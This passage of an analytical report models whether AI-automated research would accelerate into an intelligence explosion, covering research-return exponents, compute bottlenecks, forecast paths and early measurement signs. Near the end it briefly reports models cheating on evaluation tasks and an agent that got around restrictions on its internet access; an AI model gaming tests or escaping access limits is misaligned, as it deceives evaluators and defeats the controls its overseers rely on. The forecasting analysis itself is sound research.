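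Forethought also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. If each increase in computation makes new methods worthwhile, the methods available at one scale are weak evidence of how many will be available at the next. An explosion that began with far larger computers than today's might include many improvements that researchers could never have noticed before. This argument is a reason for more uncertainty in both directions, but it hardly cancels the lower estimate, which has at least some experimental support.

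None of this depends on how capable the system or its designer is. The drop in r would last as long as the amount of hardware stayed fixed, and would reverse if hardware started growing again. In practice companies will keep buying computers, so gains of this kind would arrive at the pace people build data centres, regardless of how many AI researchers there were.

### Experiments that labour cannot replace

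Multiplying the number of researchers by a thousand raises research output less than a thousandfold if they must share the same computers. How much they add depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra labour makes up for a shortage of computing power. Labour can largely replace computing power if σ is above 1, but a fixed stock of computers caps research effort if σ is below 1. Ho and Whitfill's correction, which divides r by three, assumes that σ is exactly 1.

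Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, and the companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, which suggests that computers were replacing people. The estimated σ was 2.58.

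They then measured computing power as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to a salary, even as computing itself became cheaper. By this measure, companies spent a larger share on the input whose price had risen, as they would if they couldn't do without it. The estimated σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

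The two estimates of σ imply very different growth in research effort. Suppose labour and computing power start with equal weight, and labour then grows 1,000-fold while computing power stays the same. If σ is 2.58, research effort rises about 330-fold. If σ is zero, it doesn't rise at all. Even if σ is 0.32, which is one standard error above the second estimate when the standard error allows for the poor data, research effort rises less than 1.4-fold, however much labour the company adds.

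With σ below 1, progress accelerates indefinitely only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think a negative β is fairly implausible, because a human team of constant size would then be enough to produce an explosion.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computation for every company in every year, which assumes that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed. The second version also controls for training computation, so its estimate depends entirely on how headcounts moved with prices. The first version has better data, but adding training computation to the regression lowered σ by more than 2.5. If the first version were correct, σ should not have changed.

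The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the computation is as informative as a full-scale one, the same computers can run a thousand times as many tests. This is a one-time gain if the fraction stays at a thousandth. But if researchers keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller tests, the number of useful experiments keeps growing on fixed hardware, and the ceiling rises with it. The results of Gundlach and colleagues are discouraging because the improvements that matter most at full scale can look modest in a small test.

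This limit, like scale-dependent gains, could apply to designers of any ability. It doesn't change β, but it reduces how much a larger or more capable workforce adds, so a forecaster who held r constant would still overestimate the acceleration. Better research taste would help by making each experiment more valuable, but Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equally skilled, so we can't tell from their data how much it would help.

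### Research that has to happen in order

Even with unlimited computers, some work has to wait for other work to finish. The standard law of motion doesn't account for this, because in it doubling research effort always raises the pace of progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026) finds that implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Engineers won't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, he argues, no matter how many join, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

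In his model, effective research effort is limited by either the supply of labour and other inputs or the technology for dividing the work and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. Suppose AI supplies 1,000 times the present effort, but today's methods can use only ten times. If λ is 0.5, progress then speeds up 3.2-fold instead of 32-fold.

The ceiling can rise, since better software can also improve coordination. In a simple version of the argument, it rises as A^m, where A is software quality. Once the ceiling binds, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λm − β), so progress accelerates only if m is above 1/r, or about 0.71 when r is 1.4. If m is 1 or more, the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, and the usual forecast still holds. If m is between 0.71 and 1, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If m equals 1/r, automation raises the growth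 rate but doesn't make it keep rising.

Nobody has measured m. Trammell thinks coordination has historically improved quickly enough that a shortage of researchers has been the tighter limit. If so, we can learn little about the ceiling from past data.

Replacing people with AI could also raise the ceiling in a single step. New copies of a system can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and can share their results. But copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects companies to make AI researchers more diverse eventually, and still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

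The limit depends on the number of researchers, whatever their ability. It would lower λ at the largest workforces, and a test is at least feasible. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training nanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed period. Because every group would have the same starting point and the same amount of time, the comparison would separate the effect of numbers from the rising difficulty of the problem.

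### A new approach to building AI

All the estimates of r for AI describe improvements to approaches that existed or were spreading at the time. Byrnes expects a different approach to replace today's language models eventually, and he thinks the history of language models is a guide to how quickly the new approach would improve.

Byrnes contrasts two views of machine-learning research. In the first, researchers who adopt a new approach soon get close to the best efficiency it allows with their data and hardware. In the second, thousands of person-years of further work make the approach many times more efficient. Byrnes favours the first view. He estimates that better learning algorithms have improved Transformers' efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or fewer than 3.3 doublings in about eight years, excluding the gain from correcting how developers divided computation between model size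 and data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to Transformers itself brought a 77-fold gain at 2017 levels of computation, or 6.3 doublings.

If this pattern repeats, each new approach will bring a large jump, and then improvement will soon become difficult again. A forecaster who measured a steep β near the end of one approach would conclude that progress was fading, just before the next approach restarted it. Stockfish's adoption of neural networks in 2020 may have been a small example. The long-run exponent could stay the same through many jumps, but any estimate based on a single approach would be misleading.

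Byrnes expects the next jump to be unusually sudden. He thinks the future approach would reach human level with little computation and would not depend on human training data, so developers could test ideas much faster than they can with language models. A system might then pass through the whole human range before anyone could measure how quickly it was becoming harder to improve.

This is more a conjecture about a technology that doesn't exist than an inference from the record. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models and doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence. The Transformer is also a poor precedent for a sudden takeoff, because much of its advantage appeared only over the following years, as companies trained larger models. There is no particular reason for a new approach to arrive at human level, although one could easily take a system from below that level to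 above it.

### The complexity brake

The oldest objection to an intelligence explosion is that research gets harder as it advances. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves therefore expected progress towards human-level machines to slow, whereas Ray Kurzweil expected it to accelerate.

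Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be as complicated as they feared. He estimated that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that only about half of that concerns the brain. A design that small can produce such an intricate organ only by repeating the same patterns many times, so engineers could learn the patterns without studying every connection.

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the brain is too complicated to understand, but a short design can still be very hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess. It also concerns only one design, at human level, so even if 25 million bytes are enough to specify a human brain, we couldn't infer from that how much harder each improvement beyond it would be.

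The philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion needs growth to keep accelerating through a long series of improvements, whereas research in most fields runs into diminishing returns. He cites the rising number of researchers needed for each doubling of chip density, and adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance. He concludes that people who predict an explosion haven't given nearly enough evidence for such unusual growth.

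Neither argument shows that β will rise. With constant effort and β fixed at 0.5, successive doublings of software quality might take 1 year, 1.4, 2 and 2.8. If β instead rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 1, they would take 1 year, 1.4, 2.4 and 4.8. Allen and Greaves describe steps that get harder, which happens in both series, and the records Thorstad cites show only that β is above zero.

A positive β doesn't rule out an explosion either. Chips are one of the best-known examples of diminishing returns, but Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 5 for them. Steady gains from exponential growth in computing power are also weaker evidence of diminishing returns than they seem, because several common measures of performance, such as Elo ratings, are logarithmic.

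Thorstad could reply that he doesn't need a rising exponent. If nobody knows whether r is above 1, diminishing returns may already be strong enough to stop an explosion, and those who predict one still have to show that r is above 1. That is a fair point about the burden of proof, and the wide intervals for r support it. But it is an objection to being confident that r is above 1, and it applies equally to AI below and above human level.

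Part of the complexity brake may even weaken when AI takes over research. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) found that American inventors were getting their first patent later in life, specialising more and working in larger teams. He attributed this to the growing amount that each newcomer has to learn. Each human generation has to do this learning again, but an AI company can train a system once and then copy it. To the extent that β measured on people reflects time spent learning what others already know, it will be too high for AI systems that do the research.

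### The mechanisms compared

In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham list shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might not last. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Nobody has measured how much any of the mechanisms would change the exponent once AI passes human level.

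| Mechanism | Effect on returns | Tie to human level | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples run out | Lower where checking is slow; unchanged or higher where it is cheap | Yes, through the system's level | Good for games, mathematics and code; little for slower fields |
| AI designers reach discoveries that people can't | Higher, if such discoveries are plentiful | Yes, through the designer's level | A simple model, with no data from above human reach |
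| Efficiency gains depend on growing computation | Lower while hardware is fixed | None in ability, but may coincide in time | Moderate: experiments on small models and a long extrapolation |
| Experiments limit what extra labour adds | Lower, possibly to nothing | None in ability, but may coincide in time | Weak: two estimates with opposite answers |
| Research resists being done in parallel | Lower with very large workforces, after a possible one-off gain | None in ability, but may coincide in time | Plausible reasoning, no measurements |
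| A new approach replaces the old one | A jump, then probably steep difficulty again | None | Weak: few precedents |
| Knowledge becomes more complex | Lower only if β rises; part of the burden may ease for AI | None in ability, though partly specific to human learning | Strong that β is positive, weak that it rises |

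## Forecasting with an exponent that may change

Most forecasters hold the exponent constant because nobody has measured how much any of these mechanisms would change it. A short calculation shows how much their forecasts depend on that choice.

### Tenfold in 17 months

Chan and colleagues suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, averages of the estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The growth rate of software quality then rises as A^(λ−β), or A^0.39, and the forecast takes four steps:

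1. Each doubling of A multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how quickly better software has recently doubled training efficiency.
4. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 17, and the pace is then about 11 times what it was at the start.

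At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues say this would happen if r stayed at its current value and nothing else slowed progress.

Step 3 is conservative because it starts from the present pace, even though full automation would enlarge the workforce enormously. The end of the calculation is less conservative, because the doublings shorten so quickly that, if the series continued, infinitely many would fit into 19 months. The tenfold speed-up arrives only about two months before the equation stops making sense.

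### A rise in β after three doublings

If β rises to 1.60 after software has doubled three times and nothing else changes, λ − β becomes −0.20, so each further doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

| Doublings completed | Months, β constant | Pace, β constant | Months, β rises | Pace, β rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 2.25 | 10.6 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 15.8 | 1.7 |
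| 7 | 16.1 | 6.6 | 22.8 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 31.9 | 1.0 |

The speed-up peaks at 2.25 times, then falls until progress is back to its original pace by the ninth doubling. After 17 months, software is about 45 times better than at the start, compared with about 500 times if β had stayed constant.

To model a change in the exponent alone, a forecaster has to rescale the equation's constant so that the pace is the same just before and just after the change. Without rescaling, replacing 1.01 with 1.60 when A has already risen eightfold cuts the pace at once by a factor of 3.4.

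The new β implies an r of about 0.88, which is inside the 90% intervals for two of the three fields used to compute the averages, so the rise need not be large by the standards of the existing evidence. A drop in λ from 1.40 to 0.81, perhaps from a shortage of computers, would produce the same path instead, because only the difference between the exponents matters here.

The timing of the change in β matters as much as its size. If β rises after six doublings instead of three, the peak is fivefold instead of 2.25-fold, even though the sixth doubling comes less than five months after the third. A forecaster would have to date the change to within a few months to get the peak roughly right, and none of the arguments for a change is nearly that precise.

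### The same r at a different pace

Past research provides more evidence about r than about λ and β separately. If λ is 1 and β is 0.72, r is unchanged, but each doubling multiplies the pace by 1.21 instead of 1.31, and the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17.

The slower path also needs about 12 doublings of software, or an improvement of about 3,700-fold, compared with 360-fold on the original values. The exponent therefore has to stay constant over a range ten times as wide. If r drops to 0.88 after three doublings, as in the earlier case, the speed-up peaks at only 1.8 times.

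### Returns that fall as software nears its limits

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, drops the constant-exponent assumption altogether. Davidson and Houlden suppose that software has some ceiling and that r falls steadily to zero on the way there. Their simulation repeats two lines for every doubling of software:

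next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = current r − (starting r)/N

N is the number of doublings between the starting point and the ceiling. The r here already allows for a fixed stock of computers. p is how many times the pace doubles if the amount of AI labour suddenly doubles. It replaces the separate values of λ and β used above, because it sets how sharply progress speeds up or slows down for a given r. Its median is 0.3, based on a λ of 0.6 and a weight of one half on labour. Davidson and Houlden say in a footnote to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that they know of no good evidence for that λ.

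The simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Forethought guesses that this would speed up software progress by a factor between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, and that r would then lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

Under this rule, r falls to 1 after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the ceiling, where r₀ is the starting value of r. Wherever the ceiling is, progress stops accelerating a sixth of the way there if r starts at 1.2, and nearly three quarters of the way if it starts at 3.6.

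In the median case, progress speeds up eightfold at the start but surprisingly little after that. Forethought's median distance is 11 years of progress at recent rates, which *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* converts to 44 doublings, at four a year. After about seven doublings, r drops below 1, and by then the feedback loop has added only about 17% to the pace. If r had stayed at 1.2 for all 44 doublings, the loop would have multiplied the pace by another 4.6.

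Across all its simulations, Forethought finds about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. These figures count total AI progress, half of which comes from hardware, so three years of total progress equal six years of software progress.

The same rule substantially changes the forecast from Chan and colleagues. If we start with their exponents and their 4.5 months, hold λ at 1.40, and let r fall to zero over 44 doublings, the pace peaks at about seven times its starting value and never reaches ten. The peak is about threefold with a ceiling 24 doublings away and about 17-fold with one 64 doublings away. These figures are only illustrative because the two models measure software differently, but they show that a gentle decline in returns can matter as much as a sudden one.

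The rule that returns decline steadily is a guess, and Forethought says it "could easily be very wrong in either direction". If further gains need enormous experiments, returns might fall sharply while software is still far from the ceiling. They also might not fall much until software is within a factor of ten of it.

### How far away the limits are

The distance to the ceiling is the weakest number in the simulation. Forethought builds it in two stages, both in terms of training efficiency.

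The first stage starts with the AI that automates research and ends when AI learns as efficiently as a person. A person's brain performs very roughly 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, and Forethought assumes that training the AI takes 10^28. AI therefore has to become 10,000 times more efficient to match a person, and Forethought widens this estimate to a range from 100 to a million times.

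The second stage runs from human learning to the best possible learning. Forethought lists the ways a learner could learn better than a person and estimates a factor of improvement for each.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of this size, since people don't live long enough to use all their synapses fully | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
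| Better-quality material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from physical constraints, such as slow signals between distant parts of the brain | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies, without language | 3 to 10 times |

The low guesses multiply to a factor of nearly 10^4 and the high ones to 10^14. Forethought considers the high end extreme and suspects some double counting, so it reduces it to 10^10. The two stages together give a factor between 10^6 and 10^16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this is 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

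One critic asked why a better learning algorithm should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or three million, since the known physical limits on computation hardly constrain the answer. The critic also worried that readers would mistake the equations and simulations for evidence.

Davidson largely conceded the first point. He had interviewed people about how learning could improve on the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He agreed that the true uncertainty was wider than his range and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. But he maintained that the guesses carry some information, because the interviewees might have identified no large improvements on the brain and they identified several. A gain of ten orders of magnitude is also large compared with anything so far in machine learning, where the biggest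 well-documented gain in efficiency at a fixed level of performance is about a hundredfold.

Another reader pointed out that this last comparison is weaker than it looks. The hundredfold gain is in how little computation it takes to reach an old level of performance, whereas the ceiling is on how capable a system can become with the same computation. There may be far more room for that second kind of improvement.

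Davidson then tested how much the choice matters by raising the upper end of the second stage from 10^10 to 10^16. The chance of making three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of making ten years of progress in one year rose by roughly ten percentage points, from about 15%. So the critic's objection most weakens the claim that the extreme outcomes are unlikely. The forecast of a moderate explosion depends mainly on the initial speed-up and on r.

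But the distance to the ceiling also affects r. Forethought starts from an r of 1.7 and subtracts 0.5 for the software progress it expects by 2030, which gives its median of 1.2. The subtraction assumes that r falls to zero as software improves by ten factors of ten. If the ceiling were only six factors of ten away, the same calculation would give an r of 0.85, and progress would slow from the start. R would be about 1.4 if the ceiling were 16 factors of ten away.

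### Curves that agree at first

All these forecasts assume that the growth rate is a power of A, even when that power can change. Ord shows that this assumption affects whether A reaches infinity in a finite time. It does if dA/dt is proportional to A raised to a power greater than 1. If dA/dt is instead proportional to A · log(A), growth still accelerates forever, but A is finite at every date. Ord suggests that this could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, for instance because they benefit a little from each other's work.

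In the calculation from Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software multiplies the pace by 1.31. If each doubling instead added 0.4 to the pace, growth would be of Ord's slower kind. The two would be very hard to distinguish using early data.

| Doublings completed | Pace if each doubling multiplies it by 1.31 | Pace if each doubling adds 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
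| 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 11.4 | 4.6 |

Over the first three doublings, the curves differ by at most 7%, well within the error of any existing measurement. But after 19 months, when the first curve reaches infinity, the pace on the second is 4.4 times its starting value, and it takes about 30 months to reach ten times that value.

On the second curve, β keeps rising towards λ but never reaches it, so r stays above 1 and progress always accelerates, though the acceleration weakens. Ord concludes that nobody can tell from returns over a finite period whether growth will run away to infinity, because that depends on the whole curve. He still counts returns above the threshold as some evidence of runaway growth.

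This matters even though nobody expects infinite intelligence, because forecasters use the equation to predict dates and multiples well short of infinity. The table shows a difference of more than a factor of two by the ninth doubling.

### How long each round takes

The equations also assume that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

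With rounds of finite length, A can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it. Rounds that take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on all fit into two years, but if they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit. If rounds have any minimum length, A can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each round achieves. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely, because each way of improving AI needs some irreducible amount of time.

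A minimum time for each round of improvement can limit a forecast long before the predicted pace becomes infinite. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can now take three months or more, but in their calculation the third doubling of software quality takes only 2.6 months and the ninth about 16 days. If each round doubles software quality and takes at least a month, progress follows the original forecast for six doublings and then settles at one doubling a month, 4.5 times the starting pace. A tenfold speed-up would require rounds of about two weeks.

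A company could avoid this limit by improving its software more in each round. If every round quadrupled software quality, one-month rounds would allow a ninefold speed-up. Chan and colleagues also mention that companies could keep improving one model after its main training, or shorten the runs by training more efficiently.

Forethought tested the second option in a variant of its simulation. In this variant, training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, and developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten it. The results hardly changed. But the variant allows training runs to get shorter without limit, which Ord doubts is possible.

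Ord therefore expects growth during an explosion to accelerate while automation shortens the rounds, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off near some ceiling. A forecaster who measured the exponent during the first phase would see an acceleration that was unrelated to β and that would end when the rounds stopped shrinking.

### Three forecasts instead of one

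The simplest remedy is to spread probability over a constant, a rising and a falling exponent and report what happens under each:

1. Say what A measures, and give starting values for λ, β and the first doubling time.
2. For each path, choose how far β moves and after how many doublings, keeping the pace continuous at the change.
3. Give each path a probability, and the reason for it.
4. Apply the same minimum round length and the same ceiling to all three.
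5. Report the result for each path next to its probability.

The table does this with the starting values from Chan and colleagues and, for simplicity, no minimum round and no ceiling. β changes after the third doubling, at about ten and a half months. The probabilities are invented, with more weight on the rising path than the falling one because more of the proposed mechanisms lower returns than raise them.

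| β after the third doubling | Probability | Pace after 12 months | Pace after 14 months | Tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1.60 | 35% | 2.1 | 1.9 | Never |
| Stays at 1.01 | 50% | 2.7 | 3.8 | After 17 months |
| Falls to 0.70 | 15% | 3.2 | 8.4 | After 14 months |

With these weights, the chance of a tenfold speed-up within 18 months is 65%. Someone who gave a rise in β a 60% chance would put the chance of the speed-up at 40%. With the same starting values, a forecaster who assumed a constant exponent would have treated the speed-up as certain.

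The starting values are uncertain too, so a full forecast should draw them from their intervals before applying the three paths. If there is a one in four chance that r begins below 1 and stays there, the 65% falls to about 49%.

Averaging the three paths into a single curve would be a mistake. On the falling path, the equation reaches infinity after about 15 months, so the average is infinite from then on, however small that path's probability. The probability of passing a given threshold by a given date avoids this problem because it can't exceed 1.

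The paths are identical until β changes, so for the first ten months the weights have to come from arguments about why the exponent might change. Even after that, distinguishing a pace of 2.1 from one of 2.7 would require quite precise measurements of progress.

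## Early signs that the exponent is holding or changing

The pace of progress can't by itself reveal the difficulty exponent, β, because pace also depends on research effort. Cunningham and colleagues derive an equation that keeps the two apart. Write g for the growth rate of software quality and g_E for the growth rate of research effort. Taking logarithms of the law of motion and following both sides over time gives:

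rate of change of ln g = λ · g_E − β · g

β = (λ · g_E − rate of change of ln g) / g

Suppose training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use, so g stays at 1.85 a year. With λ at 1.40, β is 1.01 if research effort grows at a rate of 1.33 a year (3.8-fold annually), but 1.59 if it grows at 2.1 a year (eightfold). A chart of efficiency would look the same in both cases, so detecting a change in β requires records of both training efficiency and research effort over the same months.

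A wrong value for λ is less of a problem. While g is steady, using twice the true value of λ doubles every estimate of β, so a lasting rise in β would still appear as a rise. But if λ itself fell, for example because a much larger AI workforce duplicated more of its own work, the resulting slowdown would be mistaken for a rise in β.

### What each path predicts

With λ held at 1.40, the law of motion predicts quite different measurements depending on whether β stays at 1.01, rises to 1.60 or falls to 0.70.

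| Measurement | β stays at 1.01 | β rises to 1.60 | β falls to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last, if AI does all the research on fixed computers | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| The same, if research effort stays fixed | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Extra effort needed after each doubling to keep the pace steady | 65% | 121% | 41% |
| Eventual doubling time, if effort keeps growing 3.8-fold a year | 4.5 months | 7.1 months | 3.1 months |

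The last row is closest to present conditions, in which companies keep adding staff and computers. Even then, a change in the exponent would appear slowly. If the exponent rose to 1.60, the doubling time would lengthen from 4.5 months to only 6.1 months after half a year and 6.7 months after a year.

These predictions apply to efficiency at a fixed amount of computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year at small scale (doubling every 20 months) but 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models (doubling every 9 months). A company whose training runs keep growing moves from the slower rate towards the faster one, and its progress could be mistaken for a falling β. Measuring efficiency separately at several fixed scales would avoid this mistake.

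Another sign is the share of improvements found in small experiments that still work in large systems. If that share stays the same as systems improve, β is unaffected. If it falls by a fifth with each doubling of efficiency, the same experiments yield a fifth fewer useful results each time, which has the same effect as raising β from 1.01 to 1.33. A company could track this by checking whether each change that helped in a small test also helped in the next full-sized model.

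The link between fields is harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. Training efficiency could keep doubling on schedule, and scores in mathematics and programming could keep rising, while each doubling adds less than the last to performance in fields where results are slow to check. If the gap between the two kinds of field stays proportionally the same, a single exponent may describe both. A widening gap would suggest that returns are falling where checking is slow, even if β for training efficiency is constant. If research taste were among the abilities left behind, self-improvement would be affected too, because γ, the gain in research effort from a better designer, would fall.

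### How soon a change would show

If β again changes after the third doubling, the forecast from Chan and colleagues would put that change at about ten and a half months.

| Doubling | Months, β constant | Months, β rises to 1.60 | Months, β falls to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Sixth | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

If β rises, the fourth doubling takes about two weeks, or 22%, longer than it would have otherwise. The fifth takes 84% longer, and the sixth takes nearly three times as long.

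Current estimates of efficiency disagree by more than the gap at the fourth doubling. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency improves threefold a year in the initial training of language models, and two estimates for the whole training process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. The corresponding doubling times are 7.6, 6.6 and 3.6 months. The two doubling times for the whole process differ by 84%, the same as the gap at the fifth doubling. Tadepalli pools several sources into a range of doubling times from 4 to 20 months. Anyone who took the early doublings from one of these sources and the later ones from another could find that β rises, falls or stays the same.

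Much of this disagreement is about the general level of progress, though, and a method that overestimates every doubling time by a factor of two still gets their ratio right. Suppose one method measures every doubling time with an independent error of about 20%. The ratio of two doubling times then has an error of about 28%. The fourth doubling should take 0.76 times as long as the third if β is constant and 0.93 times as long if β rises, a difference too small to detect with that error. The fifth should take 0.58 times as long as the third if β is constant and 1.07 times as long if it rises, a difference of about two standard errors.

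The error may be larger than 20%. The estimate that language models' training efficiency doubled every 8 months has a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. That is an error of about 26%, even though the estimate drew on more than a decade of data. With errors that large, a forecaster would have to wait for the sixth doubling. On the rising path, the fifth doubling ends about five months after β changes and the sixth more than eight months after. By then, the forecast of a tenfold speed-up after 17 months would be either nearly due or already wrong.

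A fall in β would be harder to notice in time. It would shorten the fourth doubling by only 10% and the fifth by 27%. The difference would not be close to two standard errors until the end of the sixth doubling, when progress would already be almost ten times as fast as at the start.

An acceleration would take longer to notice if improvements in AI were slow to feed back into research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* calculates how such a delay affects the growth of a small extra gain. With the exponents from Chan and colleagues and progress at its present pace, the gain would double in about a year if it fed back at once, and in about two years with a delay of half a year, which the paper treats as plausible. Failing to see an acceleration in the first year of automated research would therefore be weak evidence that difficulty had risen.

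### Errors in the measurement of progress

The simplest false sign is a slowdown on a test that has become too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so its successors can gain at most 2.4 points, however much they improve. Elo ratings similarly level off near perfect play in Hex. A slowdown that appears only on nearly solved tests is little evidence about β. Forecasters can check whether it also appears on harder tests, or measure how much computation it takes to reach a fixed score, since that amount can keep falling after the best systems reach 100%.

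Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three different values depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and it didn't consider them robust. Suppose a system attempts a task 100 times, solving it honestly 40 times, cheating 30 times and failing 30 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator discards those attempts. The task is therefore beyond the system's 50% time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

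If newer models cheat more often, a strict scoring rule makes progress look slower and a lenient one makes it look faster. A forecaster should therefore apply each rule to every model, old and new. A real change in difficulty should bend the trend under every rule. If the trend bends under only one, the cause is probably a change in how often models cheat.

Revising old estimates can change the measured trend just as new data can. Gundlach and colleagues lowered their estimate of past efficiency gains from nearly 7,000-fold to about 3,360-fold, which removed one doubling from the record even though AI itself had not changed. Someone who combined the old figure for the early years with a newer one for recent years would find a false change of pace. Recalculating the whole series whenever the method changes avoids this error.

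Mismatched dates can cause a related error. Tadepalli acknowledges that the growth of research staff in the calibration comes mostly from the period since late 2022, while the main estimate of inference efficiency covers only April 2024 to November 2025. If hiring was faster in one part of the longer period, the ratio of the two growth rates would be wrong even if each rate were accurate.

### Changes in effort that look like changes in difficulty

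Even if β stays the same, progress speeds up when research effort starts growing faster, and it may slow down if chips become scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the world's AI computing capacity and two- to threefold in laboratories' staff. Suppose a company's computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and its staff threefold, and computing gets two thirds of the weight in research effort. If growth in computing drops to twofold, research effort grows about 30% more slowly, and efficiency doublings eventually take about 40% longer. A forecaster who had counted only staff would mistakenly conclude that β had risen.

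AI labour is the input most likely to cause this mistake now. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 OpenAI report that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not publish the share itself, so they still assume that total research effort grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year. If this use of AI rose from 0.02% to 2% of research spending, it hardly affected total effort. If it rose from 0.2% to 20%, total effort grew at about 1.45 a year over that period, and an estimate of β based on 1.1 would be about a quarter too low.

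The training pauses of 2026 reduced effort for reasons unrelated to difficulty. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until late that month. In September it again paused training of its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

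A rise in β from 1.01 to 1.60 would delay the fourth doubling by two weeks and the fifth by between five and six weeks, so a pause in research of similar length could be mistaken for a rise in β. To avoid this, a forecaster can plot efficiency against cumulative research effort instead of calendar time. A pause then adds nothing to either axis, provided the record of effort leaves out the idle time. Staff may also keep running small experiments while large training runs are on hold. Several improvements would then enter the next model together and make the doubling after the pause look unusually quick, so it is safer to average over the pause and the recovery.

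Pauses can also hide progress from outsiders. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A chart of public releases would leave out that model, although OpenAI had already built it. Dating each system by when its training finished would fix this, but only the companies know those dates.

One-off jumps become easier to recognise over time, because if the exponent is constant, each later doubling should again take 76% as long as the one before. A forecaster needs at least two doublings after the jump, and preferably more, to measure that ratio.

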